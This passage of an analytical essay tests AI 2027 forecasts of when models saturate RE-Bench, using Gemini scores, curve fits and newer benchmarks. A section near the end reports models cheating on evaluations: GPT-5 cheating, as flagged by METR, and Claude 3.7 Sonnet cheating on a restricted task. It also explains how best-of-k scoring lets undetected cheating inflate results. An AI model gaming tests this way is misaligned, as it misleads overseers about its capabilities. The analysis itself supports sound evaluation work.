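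Google averaged the scores of all runs on Scaling Law Experiment, where the agent cannot see its score and so cannot pick its best attempt. Averaging limits the effect of the lucky guesses that led Lifland and Jurkovic to exclude the task.

Gemini 3 Pro scored roughly twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on Scaling Law Experiment and Optimise LLM Foundry, and about the same on the other three tasks. Much of its improvement therefore came on a task excluded from the forecast.

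Google tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode, in which the model uses more computing power to reason before answering. On Optimise LLM Foundry, it cut the running time of the finetuning script from 300 seconds to 47, while the reference solution takes 94. Google DeepMind describes this as double the human baseline score, but the normalisation formula gives a lower figure:

log(300/47) / log(300/94) = 1.60.

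The script is twice as fast as the reference solution, but that does not give it a score of 2. Google may have described the speed loosely. If it instead used 2 as the score when averaging the five tasks, the correct average would be 1.19 rather than 1.27.

Even 1.60 may be above what METR thought possible. Epoch AI lists METR's estimated maximum for each task as 1.36, 2.53, 1.25, 1.81, 2.51, 1.80 and 1.48, without naming the tasks. If the list follows the usual order, the maximum for Optimise LLM Foundry is 1.36, or about 62 seconds, and Gemini 3.1 Pro has beaten it by 15 seconds. That would support, for this one task, the view that estimates based on a week of human work are too low for AI.

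### The two scores for Gemini 3 Pro

The survey by Binksmith and colleagues lists Gemini 3 Pro's score as 1.13, while Google reports 1.04. Epoch AI confirms that the survey's figure comes from the same model on five tasks, but does not explain the difference.

Google's November report showed the results in a chart and gave no overall average, so the survey's organisers may have calculated their own. A difference of 0.09 in the average is 0.45 points across five tasks, which seems too large to come from small errors in reading the chart. The organisers may also have combined the runs differently. For example, using the best run instead of the average on Scaling Law Experiment would have raised the overall score. Both explanations are guesses.

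Gemini 3 Pro's lower score, 1.04, is the better one to compare with Gemini 3.1 Pro's 1.27, because Google published the two side by side. The choice of score makes a modest difference to how much AI appears to have improved in 2025. The best AI score at the end of 2024 was 0.61, and the best of eight human runs averaged 1.27. AI closed about two thirds of that gap in 2025 if Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.04, and about four fifths if it scored 1.13.

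### How the curve and the judged dates compare

Lifland and Jurkovic published their curve only as a graph, so any comparison with it is approximate. A reasonable stand-in is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 2.0 that passes through 0.6 in February 2025 and 1.5 in August 2026, the middle of the interval that titotal read from the graph.

| | Stand-in curve | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 1.06 | 1.04 or 1.13 |
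| February 2026 | 1.22 | 1.27 |

The AI 2027 curve did well. Its errors are smaller than the disagreement about Gemini 3 Pro's score, at least using Google's figure for that score. The rival forecast by Pimpale and colleagues was much too slow. Gemini 3 Pro passed a score of 1.0 about 13 months before their central date, though still within their 95% interval.

These results support the forecast's pace more than its assumed ceiling. A straight line from 0.6 in February 2025 to 1.27 a year later gives 1.10 for November 2025, also close to the measured scores. The ceiling matters more for the remaining rise to 1.5. The next table extends logistic curves with different ceilings through the same two scores.

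| Ceiling | Date of reaching 1.5 |
|---|---|
| 2.00 | July 2026 |
| 1.67 | September 2026 |
| 1.55 | Early 2027 |
| 1.40 | Never |

A score of 1.27 is consistent with all of these ceilings. But the trend reaches saturation between mid-2026 and early 2027 unless the ceiling is below 1.5 or only slightly above it. Lifland's median of October 2026 is within that period. His 80% interval extends to 2031, so the results so far could hardly have contradicted it.

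Jurkovic's dates fit less well, and his median of 23 December 2025 was very probably too early. It fell about a month after Google reported on Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI points out that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have beaten Gemini 3 Pro if someone had tested them. But to score 1.5, either model would have needed to be about nine months ahead of Gemini 3 Pro on the stand-in curve, or about eight months if Gemini 3 Pro's true score was 1.13.

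His distribution also gave a 65% chance of saturation before March 2026, compared with 30% for Lifland's. His 80% interval ended on 1 November 2026, and nobody had published a score of 1.5 by then. This is only weak evidence against the range, because an AI may already have been capable of that score without anyone publishing a test.

### Why the scores are hard to compare

The forecast and Google each use five tasks but share only three: Optimise LLM Foundry, Optimise a Kernel and Fix Embedding. Google's other two are the ones that Lifland and Jurkovic excluded. If Epoch AI lists the maximum scores in the usual order, the average maximum is 1.89 for Google's tasks and 1.68 for the forecast's. Google's set would then allow higher scores, though averaging the runs on Scaling Law Experiment lowers Google's result.

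The record scores the curve is based on also came from a smaller time budget, 16 hours per task compared with the 32 hours Google gave Gemini 3 Pro. When the tester keeps the best attempt, extra attempts can raise the score but not lower it, so part of the rise since early 2025 may come from the larger budget.

Cost is a bigger unknown, because saturation requires a score of 1.5 at no more than human cost. The best of eight human runs also averaged 1.27, at an estimated cost of $10,000, but Google gives no cost for Gemini 3.1 Pro's score. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, the blogger thezvi complained that Google had run its safety tests but published only a quick summary. In its cybersecurity tests, Google DeepMind found that the model did considerably worse with Deep Think than without it once running costs were included. If the same is true of RE-Bench, a Deep Think score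 could be harder to achieve within a human budget than the average of 1.27 suggests.

Cheating could make scores too high. METR reports in *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning during an evaluation detected many cases of cheating. METR does not tie those cases to RE-Bench, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already cheated reliably on Restricted MLM Architecture, one of Google's five tasks. Google's description of its method does not mention a check for the operations that this task forbids.

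Best-of-k scoring makes undetected cheating more likely to affect the result. Suppose a model cheats undetected in 5% of its runs on a task. The chance that this happens in at least one of 16 runs is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%, and if that run has the highest score, it becomes the result for the whole task. Raising a five-task average from 1.27 to 1.5 takes 1.15 extra points, which could all come from a single task. Anyone who reports a score of 1.5 will therefore need to show that they checked the highest-scoring runs for cheating.

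### Stronger models and other benchmarks

Developers do not always run new tests on newer models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), the model card for a May release, relies on the safety results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the grounds that the new model was not materially more capable in the areas that matter for safety.

Claude Opus 4.6 has a pass rate of 97% in METR's published runs. A run that barely matches the average expert counts as a pass, just like one that scores 2, so the pass rate cannot show whether the model averages 1.5.

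Pass rates also usually describe single runs, while the forecast uses the best score from many. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed only 3% of the time, yet its best-of-k score was close to the median expert's. At that rate, the chance of at least one pass in 16 independent attempts is 39%. More attempts can hardly improve Opus 4.6's pass rate, but they could still raise its normalised score. Its pass rate is good evidence that it is far better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet at these tasks, but doesn't show how close it is to saturating the benchmark.

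A newer benchmark with a similar design suggests that models from late 2026 would do very well on RE-Bench. *REE* (Xuan, 2026) tested four AI agents on 100 open-ended research problems from 23 scientific domains. As in RE-Bench, an agent receives a working solution and tries to improve it, here for up to 12 hours. The score depends on how the result compares with an established expert solution.

Claude Opus 5.5 beat the expert solution on 86% of the problems, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so on 81%. On average, both agents overtook the experts within two hours. Beating the expert solution corresponds roughly to scoring above 1 on RE-Bench, so these percentages don't show that either agent would average 1.5. But they make it quite plausible that some existing model could saturate RE-Bench.

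METR staff describe the abilities relevant to AI research as improving quickly and "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Jurkovic is a co-author.

### What a high score means for real research

Google uses RE-Bench mainly to identify models that are unlikely to speed up AI progress in a meaningful way. Google DeepMind argues that a low score indicates this because the benchmark covers only a narrow part of what AI researchers do. A high score does not show that a model would speed up progress, because the model could do well on that part and badly on the rest.

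Google's "Automation level 1" is a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost. The company also has an alert threshold to warn it before a model reaches that level. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1.27, the same as the best of eight human runs, and was still below the alert threshold. Google evidently does not think that matching the best human run means AI is close to replacing a research team.

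Epoch AI calls the tasks very "clean" because they give good feedback and rarely require several jobs at once, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. The feedback particularly suits AI agents, which check their scores much more often than the human experts did. An agent can make steady progress by testing many small changes if each test quickly returns a score. Researchers usually have no such score when they are deciding which question to study or whether a surprising result is real.

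The successful runs in REE are consistent with this. Xuan found that the agents' best solutions mostly adapted or combined established methods. Such work is useful and makes up much of human research, but it is different from inventing a new method.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested invention more directly. They asked recent models to find a machine learning technique as good as one from a human-written paper that the models had never seen. In the human technique, an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best AI attempt achieved only 15% of the human technique's performance gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Owen and Bye accept that AI can already optimise a defined metric in an open-ended way, which is essentially what RE-Bench requires. This is only one test of invention, and it compares the models with a method good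 enough to publish.

Results also look less impressive on a benchmark that hides its final test from the agent. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) reports on 45 tasks from ten areas of AI development, including choosing training data and designing models. Yi and Gosai measure how much of the gap between a working baseline and the best possible score an agent closes. If the baseline solves 11% of problems and the agent solves 74%, the agent has closed 71% of the gap (63 of 89 percentage points).

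The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 29.7%, and no model averaged more than 6.2% on pre-training tasks. The top of the scale is perfection, such as 100% accuracy or zero loss, rather than a human solution, so these scores do not mean that AI is far below human level. Perfection may be impossible on some tasks. For instance, no model can predict ordinary text with zero loss, because text is never fully predictable. Still, the results show that even a very strong model misses much of the possible improvement.

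Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) states that AI research as a whole has not accelerated significantly, but that AI is automating some components while humans remain involved. This resembles what Lifland and Jurkovic expected at saturation, when an AI would still need substantial supervision. It does not show that Gemini 4 Argon has reached a score of 1.5, since humans could remain involved in research with an AI that scores well below or well above that.
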